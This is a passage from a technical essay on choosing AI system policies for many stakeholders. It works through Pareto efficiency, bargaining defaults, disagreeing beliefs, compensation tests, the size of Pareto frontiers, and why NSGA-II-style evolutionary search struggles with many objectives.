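In each case, the method divides only the idle time, in proportion to group size, and the default determines the rest. The 300,000 people who value B get 0.4 in the last row, instead of 0.3 in the first, only because of how the controller already ran by default.

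Some defaults deserve respect. People may have planned around the existing policy. Critch also notes that each party to a negotiation has a best alternative to an agreement, and has no reason to sign if that alternative is better. But the households in this example cannot get 0.4 on their own, since they get nothing if the controller is off. The operator could therefore use the switched-off system as the default, or give up the promise that nobody will lose. Either choice needs a public defence, because it largely determines the result. Critch warns that people have an incentive to exaggerate what they could get elsewhere when the default depends on it.

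### Stakeholders with different beliefs

So far, all stakeholders have used the same probabilities to evaluate a policy. Critch considers two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the facts. Their robot will find a cake and can give it all to one of them or split it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob believes the opposite.

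Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if the cake looks red and gives it to Bob if it looks green. Alice and Bob each expect a value of 0.9 · 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even split, which is worth 20 to each.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow this policy. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. Bob gets everything if *r* is below 1/3, Alice gets everything if *r* is above 2/3, and they share in between. The colour makes no difference, except that it could break a tie at exactly 1/3 or 2/3. Critch shows that even with such a tie-break, at least one of them has an expected utility below 27.

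Fixed weights do work if the robot commits to a complete policy in advance and evaluates each person's utility using that person's own beliefs. This amounts to multiplying each person's weight by the probability they had assigned to what the robot then observes. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake shifts them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so Alice gets the cake. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, by Desai, Critch and Russell, describes this as settling a bet between the two.

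If Alice and Bob each repeat their predictions for ten cakes, treating the cakes as independent, and all ten look red, Alice's weight becomes about 3.5 billion times Bob's. Efficiency then requires the robot to almost ignore Bob's interests because his forecasts were wrong.

The meaning of "efficient" also becomes unclear. Suppose an outsider knows that the probability of red is 90%. At that probability, the bet gives Alice 27 and Bob 3. A lottery with a 70% chance of giving Alice the whole cake and a 30% chance of splitting it would give Alice 27 and Bob 6, so it dominates the bet. The bet is efficient when Alice and Bob each judge it by their own beliefs, but a similar lottery dominates it for every shared probability other than 0 and 1.

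An operator who calls a policy efficient therefore has to specify whose beliefs the calculation used. Alice and Bob are arguably entitled to their bet, since both accept it fully aware of what the other thinks. But each accepts it only because they expect the other to lose, which seems a poor basis for a policy that affects people's safety.

Critch's result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had seen evidence she lacked, she would want to learn it before betting, so sharing evidence first should remove some of these bets. If everyone ends up with the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the ordinary weighted sum works again. In guaranteed safe AI, an operator could evaluate everyone's utility with one audited world model. But stakeholders who reject the model may then see changes they would all prefer.

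### Ignoring small losses

Since one tiny loss can block a change, one remedy is to ignore losses below some threshold. This makes sense when the losses are smaller than the error in the utility estimates, but small losses add up.

Suppose the operator ignores any loss of up to 0.01. Moving one percentage point of time from C to A then counts as an improvement. Starting from 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, ten such moves leave 100,000 people with nothing, although each loss is small enough to ignore. Moving a point from C to A, then from A to B, and then from B to C also counts as three improvements, even though it returns the controller to where it started.

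Measuring every loss from one fixed starting policy prevents both problems, but it gives that policy the same influence that the default has in a bargaining problem. The operator must also decide what counts as a small loss for each person, which requires a way to compare their utilities.

### Requiring agreement from 99%

Another option is to accept a change if at least 99% of stakeholders gain. This deals with the person who profits from blackouts, and with Bob if few people share his view. It doesn't help when preferences are independent and evenly divided. With a million stakeholders, about half would then favour any given change, with a standard deviation of 500 people, so even 51% support would be 20 standard deviations above the average.

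In the original controller, the 99% rule doesn't reject any split between A, B and C, because every change hurts at least 100,000 people. Lowering the requirement to 90% would let the operator move time from C to both A and B, and repeat this until the 100,000 people who value C had nothing.

Counting the people who gain may also fail to produce a ranking. Take a controller with three stakeholders, one for each mode, and compare three splits by majority vote:

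| Split | Utility of the person who values A | Person who values B | Person who values C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Moving from X to Y helps the people who value B or C. Moving from Y to Z helps those who value A or C, and moving from Z back to X helps those who value A or B. Two out of three people support each step, so no split is best. Sen notes that French mathematicians knew of such cycles in the late eighteenth century.

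Voting rules can break a majority cycle, but different rules can choose different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three well-known voting methods each rank a different option first.

A higher threshold makes cycles harder to construct. If at least 99% must support each step, at most 1% fail to support it. In a cycle of fewer than 100 steps, those who fail to support at least one step total less than 100% of people, so somebody would have to prefer every step, including the one back to the start, which is impossible for anyone with a consistent ranking. With 100 policies and 100 equal groups, a cycle can occur. Suppose the first group ranks the policies from 1 to 100, the second from 2 to 100 and then 1, and so on. Then 99% prefer policy 1 to policy 2, 99% prefer policy 2 to policy 3,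 and so on, until 99% prefer policy 100 to policy 1. A developer with 20 candidate policies can rule out such cycles, but an operator who can choose any randomized policy has no such guarantee.

### Compensating the losers

Economists developed the Kaldor–Hicks test to judge changes that hurt some people. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay the compensation. Markey-Towler regards the test as utilitarian because it accepts any change with positive net utility and leaves compensation to politicians.

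Suppose the controller runs at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the operator considers running A all the time. The 600,000 people who value A would gain 0.5 each, or 300,000 in total. Those who value B would lose 120,000 in total and those who value C would lose 10,000. If we can add up these utilities, the change passes by a wide margin, even though 400,000 people end up with nothing.

The verdict is much easier to defend if the winners actually compensate the losers. Suppose the operator can adjust electricity bills, and a given credit is worth the same to everyone. Each person who values A could pay about 0.217, raising the 130,000 needed to compensate everyone else in full, and still be better off by about 0.283. This would be a Pareto improvement on the default, which no split of time alone could achieve.

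An operator who can make such payments should therefore include them among the available policies before testing for efficiency. But equal payments may not make up for equal losses, because a credit is usually worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. Compensation also gives people a reason to overstate their losses.

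## Estimating how many points a frontier would need

If efficiency alone cannot settle the choice, an operator may want to see all the efficient policies before picking one. ARIA's call also suggested exploring the frontier. Whether this is realistic depends on how many points the frontier has, which the operator can estimate before training any policies.

A frontier can be large because the system has many states or because it has many stakeholders. Having many states is easier to handle, since randomizing or accepting a small error usually reduces the frontier to a manageable number of points.

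### Two stakeholders and a million efficient policies

*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with two stakeholders and a frontier with very many points. The system passes through a fixed sequence of states, choosing Up or Down in each, and then stops. One way to get such a frontier is to double the reward at every step. In the first state, Up gives 1 to the first stakeholder and Down gives 1 to the second. The reward is 2 in the next state, then 4, and so on.

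With three choices, the prizes are 1, 2 and 4. Choosing Up, Down, Up gives the first stakeholder 1 + 4 = 5 and the second 2. Each of the eight deterministic policies (those that never randomize) gives the first stakeholder a different total from 0 to 7, because each whole number in that range has exactly one binary form. The two stakeholders' utilities always add up to 7, so no policy dominates another.

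With *m* choices there are 2ᵐ such pairs, all of them Pareto-optimal because the stakeholders want exactly opposite things. A system with 21 states, the last of which is the stopping state, has more than a million such pairs. If the stakeholders' preferences were independent, only about 14 of a million candidates would be Pareto-optimal.

An operator who can randomize needs only two policies, "always Up" and "always Down". Choosing between them at random, with suitable probabilities, reaches every point on the line between the two extremes, which is the whole frontier. An operator who cannot randomize can still shorten the list by accepting some error. Perny and colleagues calculate that 146 policies are enough to come within 10% of every one of the million.

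### Covering the frontier approximately

Adding stakeholders also lengthens the exact list, as the counts for random candidates showed. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in test problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. The Pareto-optimal share rose from under 5% with two objectives to more than 99% with 20.

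Accepting a small error helps much less when there are many stakeholders. A list of policies is an ε-cover if, for every feasible policy, some policy on the list is at least as good for everyone once the listed policy's utilities are multiplied by 1 + ε. In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) proved that under very general conditions there is an ε-cover whose size is polynomial in 1/ε and in the size of the problem, but exponential in the number of objectives, which here is the number of stakeholders.

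The proof assumes that all utilities are positive and lie between *L* and *U*. It divides each stakeholder's range into levels, with the top of each level 1 + ε times its bottom. This takes ln(*U*/*L*)/ln(1 + ε) levels per stakeholder, rounded up. The levels form a grid of boxes in the space of utility vectors. Two policies in the same box differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε for every stakeholder, so one policy per box is enough.

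We can remove one dimension from the count by ignoring the last stakeholder's levels, which merges the boxes into columns, and keeping the policy in each column that is best for that stakeholder. For every other stakeholder, this policy is within a factor of 1 + ε of the rest of the column. *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (Herzel, Bazgan and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that a cover can be exact for one objective. The number of policies is then at most the number of levels to the power *n* − 1, which for small ε is roughly (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹ times a factor that depends on the range of utilities.

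| Stakeholders | Points with 10 levels each | Points with 49 levels each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 49 |
| 3 | 100 | 2,401 |
| 5 | 10,000 | about 5.8 million |
| 10 | 10⁹ | about 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 10¹⁹ | about 10³² |

The formula gives 49 levels for a 10% error when the highest utility is 100 times the lowest. With only ten levels over the same range, a policy on the list could give someone 37% less utility than the policy it stands for. Even this coarse list would need 10¹⁹ points for 20 stakeholders, which would take more than 300 years to compute at a billion policies per second. For a million stakeholders with different preferences, the number of points has a million digits.

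### Could a shorter list be enough?

The grid gives an upper limit on the number of policies needed, and the shortest cover may be much smaller. In a variant of the Up-and-Down example with about a billion efficient policies, Perny and colleagues' grid method needed 194 policies for a 10% error, while the shortest cover had eight. They found the shortest cover with a greedy algorithm that works for two objectives. Herzel and colleagues report that finding it for three or more objectives is NP-hard, even given the complete list of candidates.

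Herzel and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same order as the upper one, so in the worst case even the smallest cover grows like (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹. That result is about optimization problems in general. Randomized policies might need fewer points, because their utility vectors form a convex set.

The number of policies needed to approximate a frontier can grow exponentially with the number of stakeholders. Suppose a controller has *n* modes, each valued by a different stakeholder, so that a policy is a list of *n* shares that add up to 1. One policy *y* covers another policy *x* if *x*ᵢ ≤ (1 + ε)*y*ᵢ for every stakeholder *i*. The differences (1 + ε)*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ are then all at least zero and add up to ε, so the policies that *y* covers fit inside a reflected copy of the set of all policies, scaled by ε. Because the set has *n* − 1 dimensions, the copy has εⁿ⁻¹ times the volume of the full set,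 and a complete cover needs at least (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹ policies.

For a 10% error, this means at least 10 policies for two stakeholders, 10,000 for five and 10¹⁹ for 20. The ten-level column has the same numbers, but here they are minimums.

As with the half-space test, *n* should count only distinct reward functions. The frontier also cannot have more dimensions than the set of policies, so if *D*, the number of independent ways to change the policy, is smaller than *n* − 1, the exponent is *D*. The three-mode controller has 5,151 possible splits in whole percentage points, even if all million stakeholders disagree. For the system with 50 states and two actions in each, trying ten probabilities per state would already produce 10⁵⁰ policies.

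### Listing only the corners

If the system can randomize, the operator could list only the corners of the frontier and reach its other points by randomizing among them. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that deterministic policies achieve the corners of the polytope of utility vectors. Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights finds a corner on the frontier, and different weights can find different corners.

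This works very well for the Up-and-Down example, where only two of the million policies are corners. With many stakeholders, almost every deterministic policy can be a corner. Suppose the system with 50 states and two actions keeps visiting every state whichever policy it follows. Its 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies then have different occupancy measures, each a corner of the set of occupancy measures. If there are 200 stakeholders with random preferences, their reward functions will almost certainly be varied enough that any two of these policies differ in value to at least one stakeholder, and that every policy is efficient. Each of the 2⁵⁰ policies is then best for some choice of positive weights, so the list of corners has more than a quadrillion entries.

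The operator could use only some of the corners, but would still have to search for them. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that, for *n* stakeholders and an error of ε, the operator can try whole-number weights up to 4*n*²/ε and mix the resulting policies, as long as no stakeholder's utility is more than twice another's. For a 10% error, that is about 26,000 combinations of weights for two stakeholders, 10¹⁵ for five and 10⁸⁴ for 20. Many combinations will return the same policy, and better methods need fewer combinations, but the grid of weights in *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) still grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

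A short list of corners may not help much either. The controller's corners are running only A, only B or only C. To choose a mixture, the operator still has to pick the shares *a*, *b* and *c*, which was the original problem.

### How many objectives researchers have mapped

Recent work often trains a single preference-conditioned policy instead of a list of policies. This is a network that receives the weights as an extra input and adjusts its behaviour to them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) does this for language models by writing the weights into the prompt, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) gives the approach some theoretical support. It proves that, under mild conditions, each set of weights leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal utility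 vector, and a small change in the weights moves that vector only a little.

Storing the frontier is then no longer a problem, but training still has to cover the possible weights. Lee and colleagues found that a fixed way of sampling weights can work for one pair of objectives and fail for another. Their method keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst. It took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each set of weights. They tested it with up to three objectives.

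Robotics research has gone somewhat further. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk using six objectives, including smoothness, efficiency and arm swinging.

Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, controlled a simulated traffic light with 16 objectives, each to reduce waiting in one lane. Their method compresses the 16 rewards into four weighted averages for training. Because all the weights are positive, a policy optimal for the averages is also Pareto-optimal for the 16 lanes. The policies they found had a hypervolume (the volume of the region of utility vectors they dominate) 37.9 times as large as when the same algorithm used all 16 rewards directly. However, four averages leave only three independent choices of weights instead of 15, so the method maps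 only a small part of the frontier.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 20 objectives, the most in this recent work, in a side experiment on *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark in which a simulated city planner allocates resources. They trained one preference-conditioned policy for all 20 objectives, which were very simple. Raising the weight on an objective usually raised the result for that objective. The match between weights and results scored 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no relation.

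I would not count this as a mapped frontier. Finding the true frontier would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues checked efficiency by measuring how much of the available resources the policy used. The three-mode controller would pass a check like this whenever it isn't idle. Their main benchmark stops at five objectives, and even with five, the best of four methods reached less than 30% of the ideal hypervolume on one problem.

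They also point out that the number of evenly spaced weight combinations to test grows combinatorially with the number of objectives. In steps of 10%, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 1,001 for five and about 20 million for 20. Even those 20 million are a poor sample, because each gives zero weight to at least ten of the 20 objectives.

### When a frontier is worth mapping

A developer can estimate the total computing time in advance by multiplying the time needed to compute one policy by the number of levels raised to a power. That power is the number of distinct reward functions minus one, or *D* if that is smaller. If a policy takes an hour to train and ten levels are enough, the computing takes ten hours for two stakeholders and a little over a year for five, which a developer could spread over many machines. For ten stakeholders, it takes more than 100,000 years. A preference-conditioned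 policy can reduce the computing time, but the published results also suggest a practical limit of about five objectives, or perhaps six when simulation takes little compute.

A large population can stay within this limit if it consists of a few blocs whose members have nearly identical preferences, because the operator can treat each bloc as one stakeholder. The controller's million stakeholders form three blocs, so mapping its frontier with a 10% error takes a hundred points or more, and the operator could easily compute a few thousand.

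The other good reason to map a frontier is to show people what they are choosing between. A committee may be unable to say in advance how much helpfulness a chatbot should give up to be less harmful, but have a clear opinion once it sees the curve. This works best with two or three objectives, because the frontier can then be plotted as a curve or a surface.

The committee may still need help choosing a policy. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the frontier with a small portfolio of policies, each close to the best one for some range of welfare functions.

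## Judging whether a dominance-based search will work

Evolutionary multi-objective search is a common way to find a small portfolio of policies. It improves a whole collection of policies at once and uses the Pareto test to decide which ones to keep. When almost every policy passes the test, the search loses most of its guidance. How much this harms the search depends on the algorithm and on how the stakeholders' interests are related.

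### How NSGA-II works

The best-known algorithm of this type is NSGA-II, short for non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II. Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published it in 2002, and other researchers have cited it more than 50,000 times. As Zheng and Doerr (2022) explain in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, it starts with a population of random policies and then repeats four steps:

1. Create as many new policies as the population already contains. Each is a copy of an existing policy with small random changes (mutation), sometimes after mixing two existing policies (crossover).
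2. Pool the old and new policies and sort them by dominance. The first front contains every policy that nothing in the pool dominates. Set these aside, and the policies that nothing left dominates form the second front, and so on.
3. Fill the next population with whole fronts, beginning with the first, until a front no longer fits.
4. From that front, keep the policies with the largest crowding distance, and break any remaining ties at random.

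Crowding distance is meant to show how isolated a policy is. For each stakeholder *i*, the algorithm sorts the front by utility and looks at the policies just above and just below π:

distance(π) = Σᵢ [*J*ᵢ(next above π) − *J*ᵢ(next below π)] / [highest *J*ᵢ − lowest *J*ᵢ].

A policy at the top or bottom of any of these lists counts as infinitely isolated, so it survives.

Comparing each policy with its neighbours in each stakeholder's ranking works well for two stakeholders. Within a front, a policy that is better for one is worse for the other, so the second ranking is the first in reverse and each policy has the same neighbours in both. With three or more stakeholders, policies that are adjacent in one stakeholder's ranking can be very different for everyone else.

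The three-mode controller shows what can go wrong. Every split of its time between A, B and C is Pareto-optimal, so the search puts them all in the first front and selects among them by crowding distance alone. Suppose the operator treats the three groups as three stakeholders, and the pool contains seven splits, in percent: (34, 33, 33), (35, 65, 0), (33, 0, 67), (66, 34, 0), (0, 32, 68), (0, 66, 34) and (68, 0, 32).

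Only the first split serves everybody, and it is far from all the others. But its neighbours in the list for mode A have 35% and 33%, and its neighbours in the other two lists are just as close. Its crowding distance is 2/68 + 2/66 + 2/68, or about 0.09. Each of the other six scores at least 1.4, so the search removes the near-even split first. Zheng and Doerr give a similar example with four objectives, in which the only solution that treats all four equally has the lowest score.

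### Two proofs that NSGA-II misses part of the frontier

Zheng and Doerr prove that this weakness can be crippling. Their test problem, OneMinMax, is about as simple as a multi-objective problem can be. In policy terms, a system has *B* on/off switches, divided into equal blocks. Each block has two stakeholders, one who wants as many of its switches on as possible and one who wants them off. Their utilities always add up to the number of switches in the block, so every setting is Pareto-optimal. With *n* stakeholders, the frontier has

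*M* = (2*B*/*n* + 1)ⁿᐟ²

points. For 40 switches and four stakeholders, that is 21² = 441.

The proof counts how many policies can have a positive crowding distance. Each stakeholder has only 2*B*/*n* + 1 possible utilities. When many policies give a stakeholder the same utility, only the first and last of them in the sorted list have a neighbour with a different utility. Over all stakeholders, at most 4*B* + 2*n* policies can therefore have a positive distance, no matter how large the population is. The rest have a distance of zero, and the algorithm picks among them at random.

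In the example with 441 frontier points, a population four times that size has 1,764 policies. The pool contains 3,528 policies, at most 168 of which have a positive distance. The algorithm has to delete 1,764 of the others at random. A frontier point represented by only one policy in the pool, with a distance of zero, has a slightly more than 50% chance of disappearing in this generation. Mutation finds some of the lost points again, but the algorithm keeps losing others.

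The theorem assumes an even number of stakeholders, at least four, and a population no larger than a fixed multiple of *M*, where the multiple can be any size but can't grow with the number of switches. The population then misses at least a constant fraction of the frontier throughout the first *T* generations, with probability at least 1 − *T* · exp(−*cM*) for some positive constant *c*. Covering the whole frontier therefore takes exponential time, no matter how the algorithm creates new policies. A second theorem gives the same result for three stakeholders, one who wants all switches off and two who each want one half of them on.

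Zheng and Doerr tested NSGA-II on a problem with 441 frontier points, using populations of up to 112,896 policies, 256 times the size of the frontier. Coverage soon levelled off, and larger populations helped only a little. GSEMO, a very simple algorithm that keeps every policy until it finds another at least as good for everyone, covered the whole frontier after evaluating about 88,000 policies on average. NSGA-II had not covered it after evaluating 1.76 million.

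*Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca, 2024) studies a problem where most solutions are dominated, which addresses the possible objection that OneMinMax is strange because nothing in it is dominated. Each block again has two stakeholders. One counts the unbroken run of "on" switches at the start of the block, and the other counts the unbroken run of "off" switches at the end. A block set to off, on, off, on is worth nothing to either. A setting is Pareto-optimal only if, in every block, all the "on" switches come before all the "off" switches. The frontier has the same number of points as before.

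Here the sorting step helps at first by leading the population to the frontier. But with 40 switches and four stakeholders, mutation produces an exact copy of its parent about 36% of the time and a different Pareto-optimal policy at most 10% of the time. Once the population reaches the frontier, copies therefore fill the first front before the search has found the whole frontier, and selection then depends on crowding distance.

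The conditions are similar. The number of stakeholders must be even and at least four, and the population must be no larger than a fixed multiple of the frontier. Mutation must flip each switch independently with probability 1/*B*. The proof covers three standard ways of choosing parents. It doesn't cover crossover, which made little difference in the experiments, or mutation that flips exactly one switch. One-switch mutation never makes exact copies and did much better, missing only about five of the 441 points on average with a population eight times the size of the frontier.

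Both results are about covering the frontier, which is more than an operator needs to choose one policy. In the experiments of Doerr and colleagues, nearly all the surviving policies were Pareto-optimal. But if an operator plans to choose from the final population, random deletion may already have removed the policy they would have preferred.

### When the search stops short of the frontier

On harder problems, NSGA-II may not get close to the frontier. *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives* (Purshouse and Fleming, 2003) proposes two explanations. The first is dominance resistance, meaning that with many conflicting objectives, a new solution rarely dominates an old one, even if it is better in most respects. The second is that the algorithm's preference for isolated solutions can spread the population out instead of improving it. The paper also reports that the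 range of mutation and crossover settings that worked well shrank as the number of objectives grew. The usual crossover settings did very badly with many objectives, even with large populations.

*Behavior of EMO Algorithms on Many-Objective Optimization Problems with Correlated Objectives* (Ishibuchi, Akedo and colleagues, 2011) reports runs of NSGA-II on the problem of choosing from 500 items under capacity limits, with each objective assigning its own random values to the items. Each run used a population of 200 and lasted 2,000 generations. With four or more objectives, almost the whole population was mutually non-dominated within 100 generations. After that, the highest total value in the population rose very slowly, while the spread of values grew.

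In some problems the tie-break favours bad solutions. *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with three costs to minimize, where the costs of every Pareto-optimal solution add up to 1. A solution with costs of 0.000001, 0.000001 and 100 is clearly bad, but only solutions whose first two costs are at least as low can dominate it, and those are hard to find. Its extreme third cost also tends to give it a large crowding distance, so it can survive for many generations. In the ten-objective version of this problem, NSGA-II ended up farther from the frontier than random search did.

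They consider this kind of problem unrealistic because it allows all objectives but one to be nearly perfect at the same time. That may be true in engineering, but the problem seems less far-fetched when the objectives belong to stakeholders. An AI system could serve nine groups almost perfectly by ignoring a tenth, and that policy would be very hard to eliminate with the Pareto test.

### Where many objectives do less harm

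The same 2020 experiments also show that NSGA-II often still does well with many objectives. They compared it with four newer algorithms on 18 types of problem, which differed in the shape of the frontier and of the feasible region. With ten objectives, NSGA-II failed badly on three types but had the best hypervolume (the volume of the region its solutions dominate) on nine.

This success has two limits. NSGA-II's solutions were the farthest from the frontier on 16 of the 18 types, so it apparently won by spreading them more widely. The test problems also contain variables that improve or worsen every objective at once. When a mutation changes only these variables, one of the old and new solutions dominates the other, so the Pareto test can identify the better one. The controller with safe and risky versions of equal quality has a similar structure, because everyone gains when a safe version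 replaces a risky one. NSGA-II could probably learn to avoid blackouts there, but dominance would then give it no direction for choosing among the splits between A, B and C.

Correlation between objectives helps more reliably. In the 2011 experiments, Ishibuchi and colleagues built problems with up to ten objectives, where each added objective was 90% one of the two original objectives and 10% random. The share of non-dominated solutions hardly changed as they added objectives, and the slowdown disappeared. MOEA/D, an algorithm that divides the problem into weighted subproblems, got worse as the number of correlated objectives grew, and NSGA-II came closer to the frontier on some of these problems. MOEA/D still had the larger hypervolume with four and six objectives, the only correlated problems where they measured hypervolume on all objectives. The 2020 paper cites a later study in which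 NSGA-II beat MOEA/D outright on problems with eight to ten strongly correlated objectives.

If a million people fall into two camps with small differences inside each, NSGA-II should behave roughly as it does with two objectives. The proof of its failure becomes relevant once there are three camps with opposed interests.

### Better tie-breaking

The crowding distance causes the failure in these proofs, so the most direct repair is to replace it. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024) measures distance over all objectives together and keeps the rest of the algorithm. For each stakeholder, the new rule takes the distance from a policy's whole utility vector to the closest one among the policies higher up in the sorted list. The policy's score is the sum of these distances. On the seven splits above, the near-even split now scores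 about 2.96, and a split that leaves out mode C has the lowest score, about 2.9.

Under this rule, exactly one of several policies with identical utilities has a positive score, so the algorithm deletes duplicates first. Zheng and colleagues prove that the algorithm never loses a Pareto-optimal utility vector it has found if the population is at least as large as the largest possible set of mutually non-dominated utility vectors. With a population that large, it covers the frontier of OneMinMax, LeadingOnes and two related problems in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives.

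The condition on population size is hard to meet when there are many stakeholders. For OneMinMax with 40 switches, the population must contain at least 441 policies for four stakeholders and almost 10 million for 20. The repair stops the algorithm from discarding what it finds but does not shrink the frontier.

### Reference points, weights and indicators

Other remedies guide the search with something besides dominance. NSGA-III, the successor to NSGA-II, uses reference points, which are lists of shares that add up to 1, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The algorithm rescales the utilities, draws a line from the origin through each reference point and assigns every policy to the nearest line. When it can keep only some of the policies in a front, it picks the line with the fewest policies kept so far and keeps the policy from the front that is closest to that line.

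This works very well on the controller because the operator has already chosen the policies by choosing the reference points. If the utilities already run from 0 to 1, the policy that fits the reference point (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is the split of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C.

Recent proofs confirm that NSGA-III avoids the failure of NSGA-II. *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (Opris, 2025) shows that NSGA-III can be slightly faster than NSGA-II on OneMinMax even with two objectives, because it spreads solutions more evenly over the frontier. *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (Opris, 2026) proves a guarantee for a harder variant of OneMinMax, where the search has to jump across a gap to reach the ends of the frontier. The guarantee holds even when the number of objectives grows with the problem size, up to half the number of switches.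 The paper also shows that crossover can speed up the search considerably.

However, this guarantee also requires a population of at least 2(2*B*/*n* + 1)ⁿᐟ² policies. For 40 switches (*B*) and 20 objectives (*n*), that is about 19.5 million policies, and the grid of reference points that the proof assumes would have more than 10⁴⁰ points. In practice, people use far fewer policies and reference points and give up the guarantee.

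MOEA/D chooses survivors without testing for Pareto dominance. It starts with a list of weight vectors, each of which combines the many objectives into a single score. It keeps one policy for each weight vector and replaces that policy when a new one scores better under the same weights. Similar weight vectors share solutions, since a policy that scores well under one will often score well under the others. A single score can rank policies even when none dominates another, so the search doesn't stall for lack of dominated policies. However, it finds only the compromises that the chosen weights describe, and several weight vectors may lead to nearly the same policy.

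Indicator-based algorithms such as SMS-EMOA score the whole population, usually by its hypervolume, and remove the policy that contributes least. Zheng and colleagues also report polynomial runtime guarantees for SMS-EMOA, again for a fixed number of objectives. However, each step is slow when there are many stakeholders. For *s* policies and *n* stakeholders, the fastest known method of computing hypervolume takes time that grows roughly as *s*ⁿᐟ³, which is on the order of 10²⁰ operations for 1,000 policies and 20 stakeholders.

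The hypervolume also depends on the point chosen to measure it from. When Ishibuchi and colleagues moved this point closer to the frontier in the 2020 experiments, NSGA-II came first on five ten-objective problem types instead of nine.

All three methods therefore require someone to decide in advance which compromises count, by setting reference points, weights or the terms of an indicator. With many stakeholders, any grid small enough to compute leaves out most compromises, so whoever picks the grid makes much of the choice. One could also keep the sorting step and use a stricter comparison than Pareto dominance, such as Lorenz dominance.

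### A test with 100 objectives

Li, Deb and colleagues (2017) used such a grid in *Empirical Investigations of Reference Point Based Methods*. They noted that most experiments stopped at 15 or 20 objectives, and tried 25, 50, 75 and 100. For 100 objectives, they used 500 weight vectors in five layers. Each layer has one vector per objective, which puts extra weight on that objective and the same smaller weight on all the others, so no vector favours a pair or a larger group.

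NSGA-III got worse as the number of objectives grew, and on some problems it hardly converged. MOEA/D reached the frontier but crowded its policies into a small part of it. R-NSGA-II, a version of NSGA-II that gives priority to solutions close to target points supplied by the user, did best. Its population ended up almost on the frontier and near those points.

The algorithm did well by aiming at targets that the experimenters had picked. This is encouraging for an operator who can name a few hundred targets, but it is much weaker evidence about searching a frontier with 100 objectives. The test problems were also artificial, with frontiers of a known, regular shape.

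### Recognizing a stalled run

Before starting a long run, an operator can mutate several thousand random policies and count how many mutants dominate their parents. If each mutation is equally likely to help or hurt each of ten independent objectives, about one in a thousand mutants will dominate their parents. A much higher rate suggests that the stakeholders agree enough for dominance to guide the search, at least at the beginning.

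The share of the population that is mutually non-dominated is easy to track during a run. Once it is close to 100%, sorting by dominance no longer separates good policies from bad ones. But the share also gets this high when a search succeeds, as in the LeadingOnes experiments, where nearly every survivor was Pareto-optimal.

To tell the two cases apart, the operator can fix a welfare function at the start and record its best value in each generation. Ishibuchi and colleagues did this in 2011 with the sum of the objectives. The population is probably drifting if almost every policy in it is non-dominated, the best sum has stopped rising, and the range of utilities keeps growing.

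The welfare function has to vary across policies. If the controller's operator treats the three groups as three objectives and adds their utilities, the total is always 1. Weighting each group's utility by its population gives 600,000*a* + 300,000*b* + 100,000*c*, which varies, as do the product and the minimum of the three shares.

Saving the best policy found so far outside the population also helps, since NSGA-II may delete it. Among the seven splits above, (34, 33, 33) has both the largest product and the largest minimum, but the crowding distance would discard it first.

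A flat line can still mean that no better policy exists. The operator can check by running an ordinary single-objective optimizer from the saved policy, using the same welfare function. If welfare quickly rises, the evolutionary search had stalled.

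## Cutting down the number of stakeholders the computation must carry

A search that stalls with a million objectives may work well with three, so an operator should check whether the problem needs a million. The operator can merge stakeholders who want the same things, work with a random sample, or look for the few stakeholders whose demands limit the choice. The loss from each shortcut depends on whether the operator wants to maximize the sum, the product or the minimum of the utilities.

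### Merging people who want the same thing

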